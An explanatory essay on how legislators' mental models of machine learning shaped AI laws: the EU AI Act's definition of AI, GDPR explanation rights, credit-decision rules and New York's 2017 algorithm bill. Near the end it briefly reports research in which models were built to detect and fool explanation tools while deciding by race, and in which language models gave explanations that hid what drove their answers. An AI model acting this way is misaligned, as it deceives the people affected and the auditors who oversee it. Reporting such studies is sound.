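# How lawmakers' mental models of machine learning shaped AI legislation

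## What machine learning is, and how to find a law's assumptions about it

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) give the people who build, sell and use it duties such as explaining a decision, keeping data accurate and testing a product before selling it. Each duty rests on at least one *technical assumption*, something a legal rule presupposes about how a system works, whether or not the text states it. Legislators who require a bank to explain why it refused a loan, for example, assume that the bank can find out. Many such assumptions hold for older kinds of software but fail for machine learning, the method behind most current AI.

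The best-known law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council (the member governments) adopted it in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring, and leaves most other uses alone.

### One loan decision, made three ways

Suppose a lender receives an application from someone who uses 80% of their available credit, has a credit file two years old and, according to that file, missed one payment in the past year. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

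The lender might use a program that follows rules written by a programmer. It refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year and uses more than 75% of their credit, and accepts everyone else. The applicant meets both conditions, so the program refuses the loan. Software that makes decisions using rules people wrote is a *rule-based system*, and one whose rules come from specialists, such as experienced loan officers, is an *expert system*.

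Or the lender might look up a stored record. It keeps a table of customers who have missed payments, one row each, and refuses anyone in it. The program searches for customer 4417, finds the row "4417, missed payment, 3 March" and returns a refusal without weighing that fact against any others.

The third lender uses *machine learning*, which means building a system by adjusting numbers to fit examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The examples are past borrowers, for whom the lender knows the same three facts and also whether they repaid. Training on them produces a *model*, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The numbers inside it that training sets, and that determine its behaviour, are its *weights*. This model has four, counting the constant at the start:

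score = 3.0 − 2.5 × (share of credit used) − 1.0 × (missed payments) + 0.2 × (years on file)

The applicant's score is 3.0 − 2.0 − 1.0 + 0.4 = 0.4. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into an estimated 60% chance of repayment. The lender accepts people at 80% or above, so it refuses this applicant.

Training, not a person, set the weight at −1.0, because past borrowers with missed payments repaid less often. Models that sort cases this way rely on correlation, not causation, as Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) stress in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, so the weight doesn't show why those borrowers failed to pay.

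Training takes a past borrower, computes the model's estimate, compares it with what happened, and moves every weight a little in the direction that narrows the gap. Suppose the lender adds another past borrower who repaid in full and whose three figures match the applicant's. The model's estimate was 0.6 and the right answer was 1, so the gap is 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, each weight moves by 0.1 × 0.4 × the figure it multiplies (the constant counts as multiplying 1). The four weights become 3.04, −2.47, −0.96 and 0.28, and the applicant's estimate rises from 60% to 66%. Real training repeats this for thousands of borrowers, going through them many times.

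Banks have used models not much more complicated than this for decades. In the conventional scorecard that *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes, each category of credit use, missed payments or file age has a value based on how people in that category repaid in the past, and the bank multiplies that value by a fitted weight.

### What four common demands mean for each

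**Explaining a decision.** The first lender can quote its rule and the second can show the row. The third can print the whole sum, but US law requires lenders to give a narrower answer, the "principal reasons" for a refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces this duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which regulators apply through rules called Regulation B. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit, according to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022).

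The official commentary on Regulation B gives two example methods for picking those reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose people who only just pass average 70% credit use, 0.3 missed payments and 2.5 years on file. The applicant loses 0.25 points on credit use, 0.7 on missed payments and 0.1 on file age compared with them, so the main reason is the missed payment. If all applicants average 40% credit use, 0.5 missed payments and five years on file, the losses become 1.0, 0.5 and 0.6, and the main reason is credit use. Both answers are correct and come from the same four weights, so even for a model that fits on one line, "the reason" depends partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

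**Correcting the data.** The applicant proves that the missed payment was a bank's mistake. The first lender changes a 1 to a 0, and its rule no longer applies. The second removes the row. The third recomputes the sum as 3.0 − 2.0 − 0 + 0.4 = 1.4, which gives just over 80%. All three now accept the applicant. But the third lender's file of past borrowers can also contain errors. Any false missed payments in it helped set the model's weights, and correcting the file doesn't change the model until the lender retrains it.

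**Delete my record.** Consider the past borrower whom the third lender added. A set of written rules holds nobody's data, and in a table the lender can erase the row and its effect together. The trained model is harder. The lender can erase the borrower from its training file, and the weights will still be 3.04, −2.47, −0.96 and 0.28. None of those numbers is the borrower's record, yet the borrower moved all of them. The dependable way to undo that is to train again without the row. (Much larger models raise a further problem, *memorisation*: they can reproduce particular training examples nearly or exactly.)

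A law that requires a system to be approved only once assumes that the system will stay the same. An inspector's check of the written rules remains valid until someone edits them. The lookup program may stay the same for years while its answers change daily with its rows, so an inspector would do better to check how rows are added. A trained model computes the same function as long as its weights are fixed. After retraining, it is a different function under the same name, and an applicant whom the approved version scored at 60% gets 66% from the new one.

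A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also consists of weights, but typically billions of them, and its training examples are passages of text. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) describes how developers train the model by having it predict missing words and adjusting its weights until it does so well. This training is not specific to lending or any other job, so the same model can draft the refusal letter, summarise the application and write the lender's software. The AI Act therefore has a separate term for it, *general-purpose AI model*. Its behaviour changes with the wording of an instruction and with fine-tuning, a round of further training for a particular use. It can also differ between runs, because the model gives each possible next word a probability and the software around it usually draws one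 at random according to those probabilities. If "accept" has a probability of 55% and "refuse" 45%, two identical applications can get opposite answers.

### Misconceptions, outdated assumptions and deliberate demands

When a duty fits a system badly, the drafters may have made a mistake, but there are two other possibilities.

A *misconception* is a technical assumption that was already false of the systems the rule covered when legislators drafted it. For example, an order to erase a former customer's "entry" from the four-weight model would rest on a misconception, because the model has no entries. Real cases are usually more open to dispute. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", contains a misconception because it attributes intent to a statistical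 process. That conclusion seems hasty, since "purposefully" can equally describe the company that designed the technique, and the article also covers techniques that merely have the effect of distorting people's behaviour.

An *outdated assumption* was true when legislators drafted the rule and later became false. Wang and Barocas find several in the tools that policymakers developed for models with a single task. A lender can test its credit model by keeping some past borrowers out of the training data and counting how often the model is right about them. This is an *evaluation*, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and it works well because the task is fixed and the right answers are known. Legislators who required such tests for credit models were right about the technology. A language model has no single task to test, and a good result in one use is weak evidence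 about the next. The same assumption would therefore be a misconception in a bill written for language models after they were in wide use.

A *deliberate demand* is a rule by which legislators knowingly require something that current systems lack, to change those systems or keep them out of use. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, contains a clear example. It bans the sale of systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The legislators noted that "nudification" apps had proliferated and listed measures a provider could take, including filters and training a model to refuse. They knew that products on the market lacked these measures, so a provider's objection that its system cannot comply does not reveal an error in the law.

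### How bills change on the way to becoming law

Telling these apart requires knowing who wrote which words, and when. In the EU, the Commission drafts the proposal. A committee of the Parliament then appoints one member, the rapporteur, to prepare its report, usually with amendments (European Parliament, *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*). The Council works out its own position, and Parliament and Council must agree on an identical text. Most of the bargaining takes place in trilogues, informal meetings of negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) describes the working document, which has three columns for the institutions' positions and a fourth for the compromise. In the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, 86% of proposals passed at first reading, which leaves few later rounds in which the public can watch a text change.

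In the US Congress, members can amend a bill in committee and again on the floor of each chamber. The House and the Senate must pass the same text, which the president signs or vetoes. State legislatures work similarly, with a governor in the president's place. In both the US and the EU, changing a law already in force takes another law. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026.

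### Four kinds of record

The text of a law is the record that binds people, and for any duty in it, it is useful to ask what would have to be true of a system for someone to obey. The commentary on Regulation B requires that a lender's reasons "relate only to those factors actually scored". A lender can do that only if its system scores separate factors, as scorecards do. The dispute over "purposefully" shows the limit of this method, because a single word may be loose drafting and reveal no belief about machines.

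A law's official explanatory memorandum gives the proposer's reasons. In the *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the AI Act proposal, the European Commission cites a call from EU leaders to address the "opacity, complexity, bias" and partial unpredictability of certain AI systems. People working from this list can hardly have believed that every AI decision is easy to interpret, and the Commission still states on its public *AI Act* page that it is often impossible to find out why a system made a particular decision. The Act's transparency duties therefore look more like a deliberate demand than the result of a misconception. The memorandum is evidence only of what the Commission thought when it proposed the Act. Parliament and Council give their reasons for the final text in the recitals, which are numbered and placed before the articles.

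Testimony, which is what legislators and witnesses say at hearings or submit in writing, gives the closest view of how an individual pictures the technology. A member who asks a company where in the model it keeps a customer's file is probably picturing a database. But that member has only one vote, and the witness may have a product to protect. For EU laws, the record is also limited at the decisive stage, the trilogue negotiations. Del Monte notes that Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of these negotiations, and the EU's Court of Justice has remarked on the lack of detailed and uniform minutes.

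Later amendments are the easiest record to misread, because one amending law can contain changes with quite different causes, each needing its own explanation. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. In the second recital, Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards, late national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected, not to a discovery that the duties were technically impossible. A minister quoted in *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's statement on the adoption, spoke of a more competitive Europe. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and holds that Brussels mainly gained time for itself. The same law also bans nudification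 apps, and the stated grounds for that ban do include technological developments since 2024.

Official reasons may also leave out pressure from outside. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) records that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source AI providers such as the French company Mistral, and that large technology firms and the German non-profit LAION also lobbied. *David and Goliath* (2019), a study of privacy lobbying in the EU, points out that the consultation on a draft is a main occasion for lobbying, so interest groups are at work before anyone tables an amendment. An amendment that narrows a duty may therefore reflect a better grasp of the technology, a successful campaign, or both. The case for a misconception is much stronger when the records show that a drafter stated the belief beforehand, that someone objected at the time and explained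 why it was false, and that the amendment removed that belief and little else.

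## How lawmakers describe and define AI

Legislators who regulate AI usually have to define it first, and their definitions are the most direct written evidence of how they picture the technology. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young et al., 2020) compared definitions in policy documents with those that AI researchers prefer. It used a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which classifies definitions by whether they measure a machine against humans or against an ideal of correct performance, and by whether they concern how the machine thinks or how it behaves. Deutsche Telekom's definition, "imitation of human intelligence processes by machines", concerns human thought. A definition based on ideal behaviour would cover any system that pursues a specified goal effectively, such as a credit model that predicts repayment, even if a loan officer would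 reason differently.

The team surveyed 98 AI researchers in May 2019 and 86 in July, recruiting them through mailing lists. Only 18 people in the first survey wrote a definition, and 13 of those definitions were of the ideal kind. In the second survey, participants chose among four ready-made definitions, and 65% preferred an ideal one. The policy sample consisted of 40 English-language documents from 2017 to 2019 with "artificial intelligence" in the title. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the rest, 57% emphasised human thought or behaviour. By a cruder measure, the word "human" occurred in 62% of the documents' definitions and 28% of the researchers'.

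This is weaker evidence about lawmakers than the paper's title suggests, because companies and campaign groups wrote many of the documents. One definition did come from legislators on the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, who described software that can "simulate elements of human behaviour such as learning, reasoning and classification". *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) is a later and larger study that gives more direct evidence about the law. It examined 100 laws, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Thirty-two did not define AI, and 36, just over half of the rest, described it as mimicking humans.

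The choice affects which systems officials notice. In the first survey, 80% of researchers agreed that automated number-plate readers are AI, and 74% agreed that software that compares police booking photos is. Krafft and two co-workers had earlier found that city employees did not think of either as AI. An official who pictures AI as a humanlike machine is unlikely to report a number-plate reader under a new AI rule. That picture is also too broad, because it includes simple programs that seem intelligent. Weitzel's example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that persuaded many people it was intelligent even though its whole script took up only a page and a half.

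Krafft and colleagues also worried that human-centred definitions apply mainly to hypothetical future machines. This objection is weaker now that chatbots do much of what those definitions describe, but the definitions still fit number-plate readers just as badly.

### Legislators who do not use AI

In the Axios article *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) reported that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors had rarely or never used AI. "Heavens no," said Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee. Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, wanted a "primer on AI". By contrast, Senator John Hickenlooper uses AI "for everything", and Representative Don Beyer went back to school for a master's degree in machine learning. Because the article is based on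 interviews rather than a survey, it cannot show what share of Congress does not use AI.

Representative Frank Pallone, who doesn't think he has ever used AI, replied through a spokesperson that nobody needs to take heroin to know that it needs regulating. This is a good argument that lawmakers can decide whether to regulate AI without using it. But the comparison also suggests that deciding how to regulate AI takes technical knowledge, as regulating a drug takes pharmacology, and that use doesn't provide this knowledge. Hours with a chatbot will not teach anyone that a credit model becomes a different function after retraining. Use does teach some things, though. Senator Tim Kaine, who relies on reading about AI, had noticed that a tool for summarising e-mail chains often gets them wrong.

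The answers reveal more about what these politicians count as AI. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse thought he didn't use AI, except that a Google search "kicks off an AI thing". Senator Susan Collins said that it "pops up on my phone occasionally". Both seem to mean software that writes text. But the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give a spam filter trained on labelled e-mails as a standard example of an AI system. By that definition, senators who use ordinary e-mail have probably used AI for years.

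### The European Parliament and the "electronic person"

In early 2017, lawmakers usually pictured AI as a robot. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a nonbinding resolution asking the Commission to propose legislation. Parliament adopted it that February by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. Its first recital mentions Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, and a later one cites the laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being.

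Members of the European Parliament wrote that Asimov's laws must apply to the people who design, produce and operate robots, because the laws "cannot be converted into machine code". They were right on that technical point. Another version of the passage, from the European Parliament (2017), opened with "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware", but the adopted text doesn't include those words.

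The European Parliament wanted a common EU definition of "smart" robots that took account of several characteristics, including "at least a minor physical support". Learning from experience was optional. The definition would have fitted a credit model or a chatbot badly because neither has a body, although the same resolution noted that machine learning made it harder to ensure non-discrimination and transparency.

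The idea of electronic personality came from an argument about liability. Members reasoned that robots which learn from their own experience will act in unforeseeable ways. The more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a tool its maker or owner controls, and when it makes its own decision, the ordinary rules may not identify anyone who should pay for the damage. Parliament therefore asked the Commission to consider six options. Most concerned compulsory insurance and compensation funds, but the last was to create a legal status "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would be "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. Parliament insisted that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

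Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter against giving robots legal personality in March 2018, while the Commission was preparing its first strategy on AI, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018). By mid-April, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed it, Euronews (2018) reported. They rejected the premise that nobody could prove liability for what a self-learning machine did. They blamed that premise on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots" and a superficial understanding of self-learning, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. They also objected, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, that a legal status modelled on that of natural persons would give robots human rights, such as a right to dignity. That objection alone doesn't defeat the proposal, since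 companies have legal personality without a right to dignity.

Parliament abandoned the idea in another resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which it adopted by 626 votes to 25. Members now thought it "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because harm is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. But they still believed that opacity and autonomy could make it "very difficult or even impossible" to trace a harm to a particular human input or design decision. Members kept this technical assumption and changed the remedy, so that whoever creates, maintains or controls the risk has to pay. The letter's influence is uncertain, because the resolution cites many documents, including a 2019 report by an expert group on liability, but not the letter.

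The 2020 resolution also no longer pictures AI as a robot. It counts "simple statistics" as AI, alongside machine learning. Members also suggested that the term "automated decision-making" might be less ambiguous. New York City had already used a similar term, "automated decision systems", in a 2018 law.

### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The Commission took the same broad view when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its definition, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reproduces, had two parts. An AI system was software that could generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions for objectives set by humans, and that its developers had built with at least one technique from a list in Annex I. That list, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three entries:

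- machine learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems;
- "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods" (Bayesian estimation means revising a probability as evidence comes in).

Member states objected early. In comments the Council of the EU circulated in November 2021, the Netherlands warned that the definition and the list together could cover minimal-risk algorithms and overburden small firms. Denmark wanted to agree on the scope and the definition first.

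Parliament and the Council removed the list. The final Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with "varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Parts of this wording match an earlier definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Krafft and colleagues recommended that definition in 2020 because it covered existing technology such as number-plate readers. The version they quoted did not contain the word "infers".

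In the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, the word "infers" is now mainly what separates AI from other software. All software is "machine-based", and the European Commission's guidelines confirm that the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. Under the same guidelines, an expert system that turns a person's input into a recommendation is autonomous enough to qualify. Engineers often use "inference" for running a trained model on a new input, but the Commission reads "infers how to" more broadly, as a description of how people built the system. Recital 12 lists the techniques that qualify as machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which were the first two entries in the draft's deleted annex. The Commission even counts "search and optimisation methods", formerly in the third entry, as logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Little more than the general reference to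 statistics has disappeared from the old list.

The one new limit in Recital 12 is that the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

### Four systems under each version

| System | 2021 proposal | Final Act (2024) | Commission guidelines (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | Covered if it makes a statistical forecast | Not covered if a person wrote the rule | Not covered |
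| Logistic regression | Covered | Covered, on a plain reading | Apparently not covered, but disputed |
| Hand-written expert system | Covered by name | Unclear | Usually covered |
| Chatbot | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A shop owner who uses a spreadsheet to predict next month's sales by averaging last year's is using a statistical approach to produce a prediction, so the spreadsheet was arguably an AI system under the 2021 text. The Commission's guidelines exclude both standard spreadsheet software and simple predictions based on an average.

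The four-weight loan model from the previous section, which fits in one spreadsheet cell, is a harder case. It is machine learning because its weights came from training, but if a loan officer had chosen the same weights by judgement, the formula would be a rule written by a person. Two identical cells could therefore have different legal status under the final Act, depending on how their weights were chosen.

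That loan model uses logistic regression. It learns from data, so it seems to meet the final Act's definition. But in its guidelines, the European Commission excludes systems that improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It concedes that these models can infer but considers them "basic data processing", and treats many years of established use as a sign of this.

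The passage, which is in guidance and not in the law itself, contains a misconception. Logistic regression is a type of model, and optimisation is the procedure that finds its weights. Developers also train chatbots by optimisation. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (Irish Council for Civil Liberties, 2025) objected that a technique's age is irrelevant, and argued that the exclusion covers regression only when people use it to speed up other calculations, not when it helps decide who receives a public benefit. The Commission kept the disputed sentences in the version it adopted that July.

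Poor technical understanding may not fully explain the exclusion. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the financial sector, especially banks, had asked for it.

Suppose doctors write several hundred rules linking symptoms to diseases, and a program called an expert system combines them to suggest a diagnosis. Recital 12 counts the program as AI because it infers from "encoded knowledge", but also appears to exclude it because natural persons wrote all the rules. One could reconcile the two by asking whether the program chains rules together to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down, or only carries out fixed steps. The Commission doesn't clearly make that distinction. It calls early medical expert systems a "prominent example" of AI and later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". *The Commission's guidelines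 on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025) criticized the draft's examples because they seemed to lack any obvious underlying logic.

**The chatbot.** This is the only one of the four whose status never changed. It is built with machine learning and generates content, which was already on the list of outputs in 2021. (The general-purpose model inside it has a definition and duties of its own.)

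The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. Until it does, a company has to choose between the Commission's reading and the text of the Act.

### What a misplaced boundary costs

A definition that is too broad can burden people whose software poses little danger, as the Netherlands feared. Weitzel calculates that a quarter of the jurisdictions surveyed use definitions that would cover a dollar-store calculator. This matters less than it might seem in the AI Act, because the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements.

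In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) pointed out that a broad definition of AI can leave people with less protection. When an EU law fully harmonises a field, member states must set aside conflicting national rules. The proposal covered all AI systems, and its definition captured features of most software, but nearly all its duties applied to a much smaller group. The Act might therefore stop a country from limiting the carbon footprint of low-risk AI products, even though it required nothing of those products itself. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also doubted whether France's existing transparency rules for public-sector algorithms would survive.

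A narrow definition leaves some systems outside both the bans and the high-risk duties. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, but on the Commission's apparent reading, none of the three lenders in the previous section uses AI. The first applies a rule that a person wrote, the second looks up a record, and the third uses logistic regression. A competitor that refused the same applicant using a more complicated model would have to meet all the high-risk duties.

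The Commission's stated grounds for that result are simplicity of processing and long use. Long use is a poor test because any successful technique will eventually meet it. The computer scientist John McCarthy complained of the same habit in ordinary speech: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." One could also defend the result as a reward for models that are easier to understand, but that is not among the Commission's stated grounds.

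Weitzel recommends that legislators decide, for each law, whether it would be better for the definition to cover too much or too little. For the AI Act, covering too much seems the less harmful mistake, since the law usually imposes no duties for harmless systems that meet the definition. Legislators could address the problem for national rules separately, by writing a clause for low-risk AI like the one in the EU's tobacco directive, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius use as a comparison. That clause lets member states go further than the directive in some areas.

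## Rights to an explanation and demands for source code

Legislators gave people rights over computer decisions decades before any tried to define AI. France's data protection act of 1978 entitled people "to know and to dispute the data and logic used in automatic processing" when someone used the results against them. It also barred courts from basing a judgement of anyone's conduct on an automatic profile of their personality, and governments and companies from relying on such a profile alone. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces later European rules to these provisions.

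A right to dispute a program's logic depends on someone being able to read that logic. In 1978 it was safe to assume that someone could, because programmers had written the rules in most software of this kind, and a credit scorecard was a short table of points.

Only a few countries copied France before the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 spread the idea. Article 15 of the Directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on an automated evaluation of things such as their creditworthiness or conduct. Article 12(a) added a right to "knowledge of the logic involved". Bygrave, a legal researcher in Norway, pointed out that this second right also required the organisation making the decision to understand and document the automated steps, and to be able to tell people at least which categories of data it used and what role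 each played.

The rights were narrower than they sound. Bygrave thought a bank could still let a machine refuse cash to a customer with an empty account, because that involves no judgement of the person, whereas an automated analysis of the customer's payment history would fall under Article 15. Even a successful objection could only make the bank review its criteria, not change them.

### Expert systems and the people who trust them

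The European Commission explained its thinking in commentaries that Bygrave quotes. In 1990 it worried that institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" and give them no say in the outcome. In 1992 it added that results from "more and more sophisticated software, and even expert systems" look objective and incontrovertible, so a human decision-maker may give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

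The word "even" suggests that the Commission thought expert systems were the most advanced software an organisation was likely to use. An expert system can usually print the chain of rules behind its conclusion, so a right to know its logic is easy to satisfy. Artificial neural networks have no such chain, and by 2000 Bygrave was already listing them among the techniques that made profiling more effective.

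The Commission's assumptions about people have held up better than its assumptions about machines. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it didn't flag. They also followed its advice when it contradicted both their training and instruments that were always accurate. People without the aid did better at the monitoring task.

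The Commission's remedy was to involve a person. It accepted automatic approval of loans but wanted a "flesh and blood" study of the case before a refusal. An official who signs whatever the score suggests would comply with that rule but defeat its purpose. Bygrave therefore interpreted "solely" loosely, counting a decision as automated unless somebody actively assesses the machine's result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it.

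### The dispute over the GDPR

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it replaced the Directive in 2018. The GDPR kept the Directive's phrase "logic involved" and added to it. Under Articles 13 and 14, an organisation that makes solely automated decisions of this kind must tell people so around the time it obtains their data, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later. Article 22 repeats the right not to be subject to such decisions. Where it allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result.

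None of these four articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Recital 71 does, but recitals only guide interpretation and create no rights by themselves. In *A Case for Clarity In the Age of Algorithmic Injustice*, Kagan recommended the GDPR's language to New York's lawmakers and quoted the recital's right to an explanation as though it were binding.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied that the right existed. The drafting history supported them, because the European Parliament had wanted an explanation right in the article itself and the final text moved it to the recital. They also argued from timing. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to inform people before it has made any decision, when it can only describe how its system works in general.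 Article 15 uses the same words, so on their reading it requires no more than that.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and, in particular, help them contest a decision. They also doubted that information about a system can be separated from information about its decisions. They are right about the four-weight loan model, since an applicant who has the formula and their own file can calculate their score. With a model of millions of weights, the two kinds of information differ. "We consider your payment history" is true of the system but doesn't explain why any particular applicant was refused.

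The Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated CK a poor risk. CK asked for the logic behind the assessment, and the agency cited trade secrecy. An Austrian court found that the agency had not explained enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling disagreed, so CK sued again.

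The Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in reaching a specific result. A company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the processing, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

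### What an explanation method can deliver

The Court's suggestion corresponds to a *counterfactual explanation*, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell had proposed for companies that don't want to disclose how their models work. It tells people what would have had to be different for them to get a different decision. To find one, the lender changes one fact in the refused application and runs the model again, repeating this until the decision changes.

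The invented applicant from the loan example scored 0.4, and acceptance takes about 1.39. Three separate changes each raise the score to 1.4:

- no missed payment;
- credit use of 40% instead of 80%;
- seven years on file instead of two.

All three explanations are true, and the lender can choose which one to send. Only the second gives the applicant something to do this month. The method requires only the ability to run the model, so it works just as well for a model with millions of weights.

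Other methods divide responsibility for a refusal among the facts. The most popular uses Shapley values, a concept from game theory, which average each fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added. Suppose a more complicated model gives a 90% chance of repayment to people with low credit use and no missed payment. High credit use alone lowers this to 85%, a missed payment alone also lowers it to 85%, and the two together lower it to 60%. If credit use is added first, it accounts for 5 points of the drop and the missed payment for 25. If the missed payment is added first, the numbers swap, so each fact averages 15 points.

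An applicant who reads "missed payment: 15 points" will probably conclude that without the missed payment their estimate would be 75%, still short of the 80% they need. In fact it would be 85%, and the lender would accept them. The Shapley values divide the total correctly, but they don't answer the question most applicants have.

The applicant also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the method. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) studied two widely used methods that query a model with many altered versions of a case. The researchers built models that detected the altered cases and gave them harmless answers, while deciding real cases by race. The explanations often named an irrelevant factor and left out race.

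A language model can write an explanation of its decision, but the explanation is another output and may not match what produced the decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

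The French act was written for rules that someone had chosen and could be asked to defend, and none of these methods produces such a rule. An applicant can argue that a written rule about missed payments is unfair to people whose employer paid them late. If the model instead has a trained weight of −1.0 for missed payments, the applicant learns only that past borrowers who missed payments repaid less often.

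### Was the explanation duty a deliberate demand?

One defence of the duty to explain is that it should be hard to meet. On this view, a lender that can't explain its model should use a simpler one, and a law that forces it to do so is working as intended. Bygrave's reading of the 1995 Directive has this effect, since it requires organisations to understand the systems they use.

This is a reasonable case for keeping the rule but a weaker account of why legislators wrote it. In its commentaries from the early 1990s, the Commission named expert systems and expressed no concern that a program's logic might be impossible to state. The 1995 right therefore seems to reflect an outdated assumption. The GDPR is harder to classify. The opacity of large trained models was widely known by 2016, so legislators may have kept the phrase on purpose. But they took it from a 21-year-old text, and people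 who wanted to drive opaque models out of lending are unlikely to have moved the explanation of individual decisions to a recital. Article 86 of the AI Act is more likely to be a deliberate demand, because the Commission had already given opacity as a reason for that Act. The article gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role.

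Lenders can compute counterfactuals for any model, however complicated. If counterfactuals satisfy the duty to explain under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, current systems can meet that duty, and it puts little pressure on anyone to choose a simpler model.

### New York City's 71 words

New York's city council tried a more direct approach. James Vacca, who represented the East Bronx and chaired the council's technology committee, was annoyed that nobody could properly explain the "criteria and formula" behind staffing at his local police precinct. In May 2017, he and two young staff members began drafting a bill, according to *New York City's Bold, Flawed Attempt to Make Algorithms Accountable*, a New Yorker article republished by ArtsJournal. Julia Powles, who wrote the article, also disputed Wachter's reading of the GDPR.

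Vacca and six colleagues introduced the bill, Int. 1696, on 24 August. By Kagan's count, it would have added 71 words to the city's open data law. Its text, printed in the New York City Council's *Minutes of the Proceedings for the Stated Meeting* (2017), covered every agency that used "an algorithm or any other method of automated processing" to target services, impose penalties or police people. Each agency would have had to publish the system's source code on its website and let the public submit data to the system and see the results. The law was to take effect 120 days after enactment.

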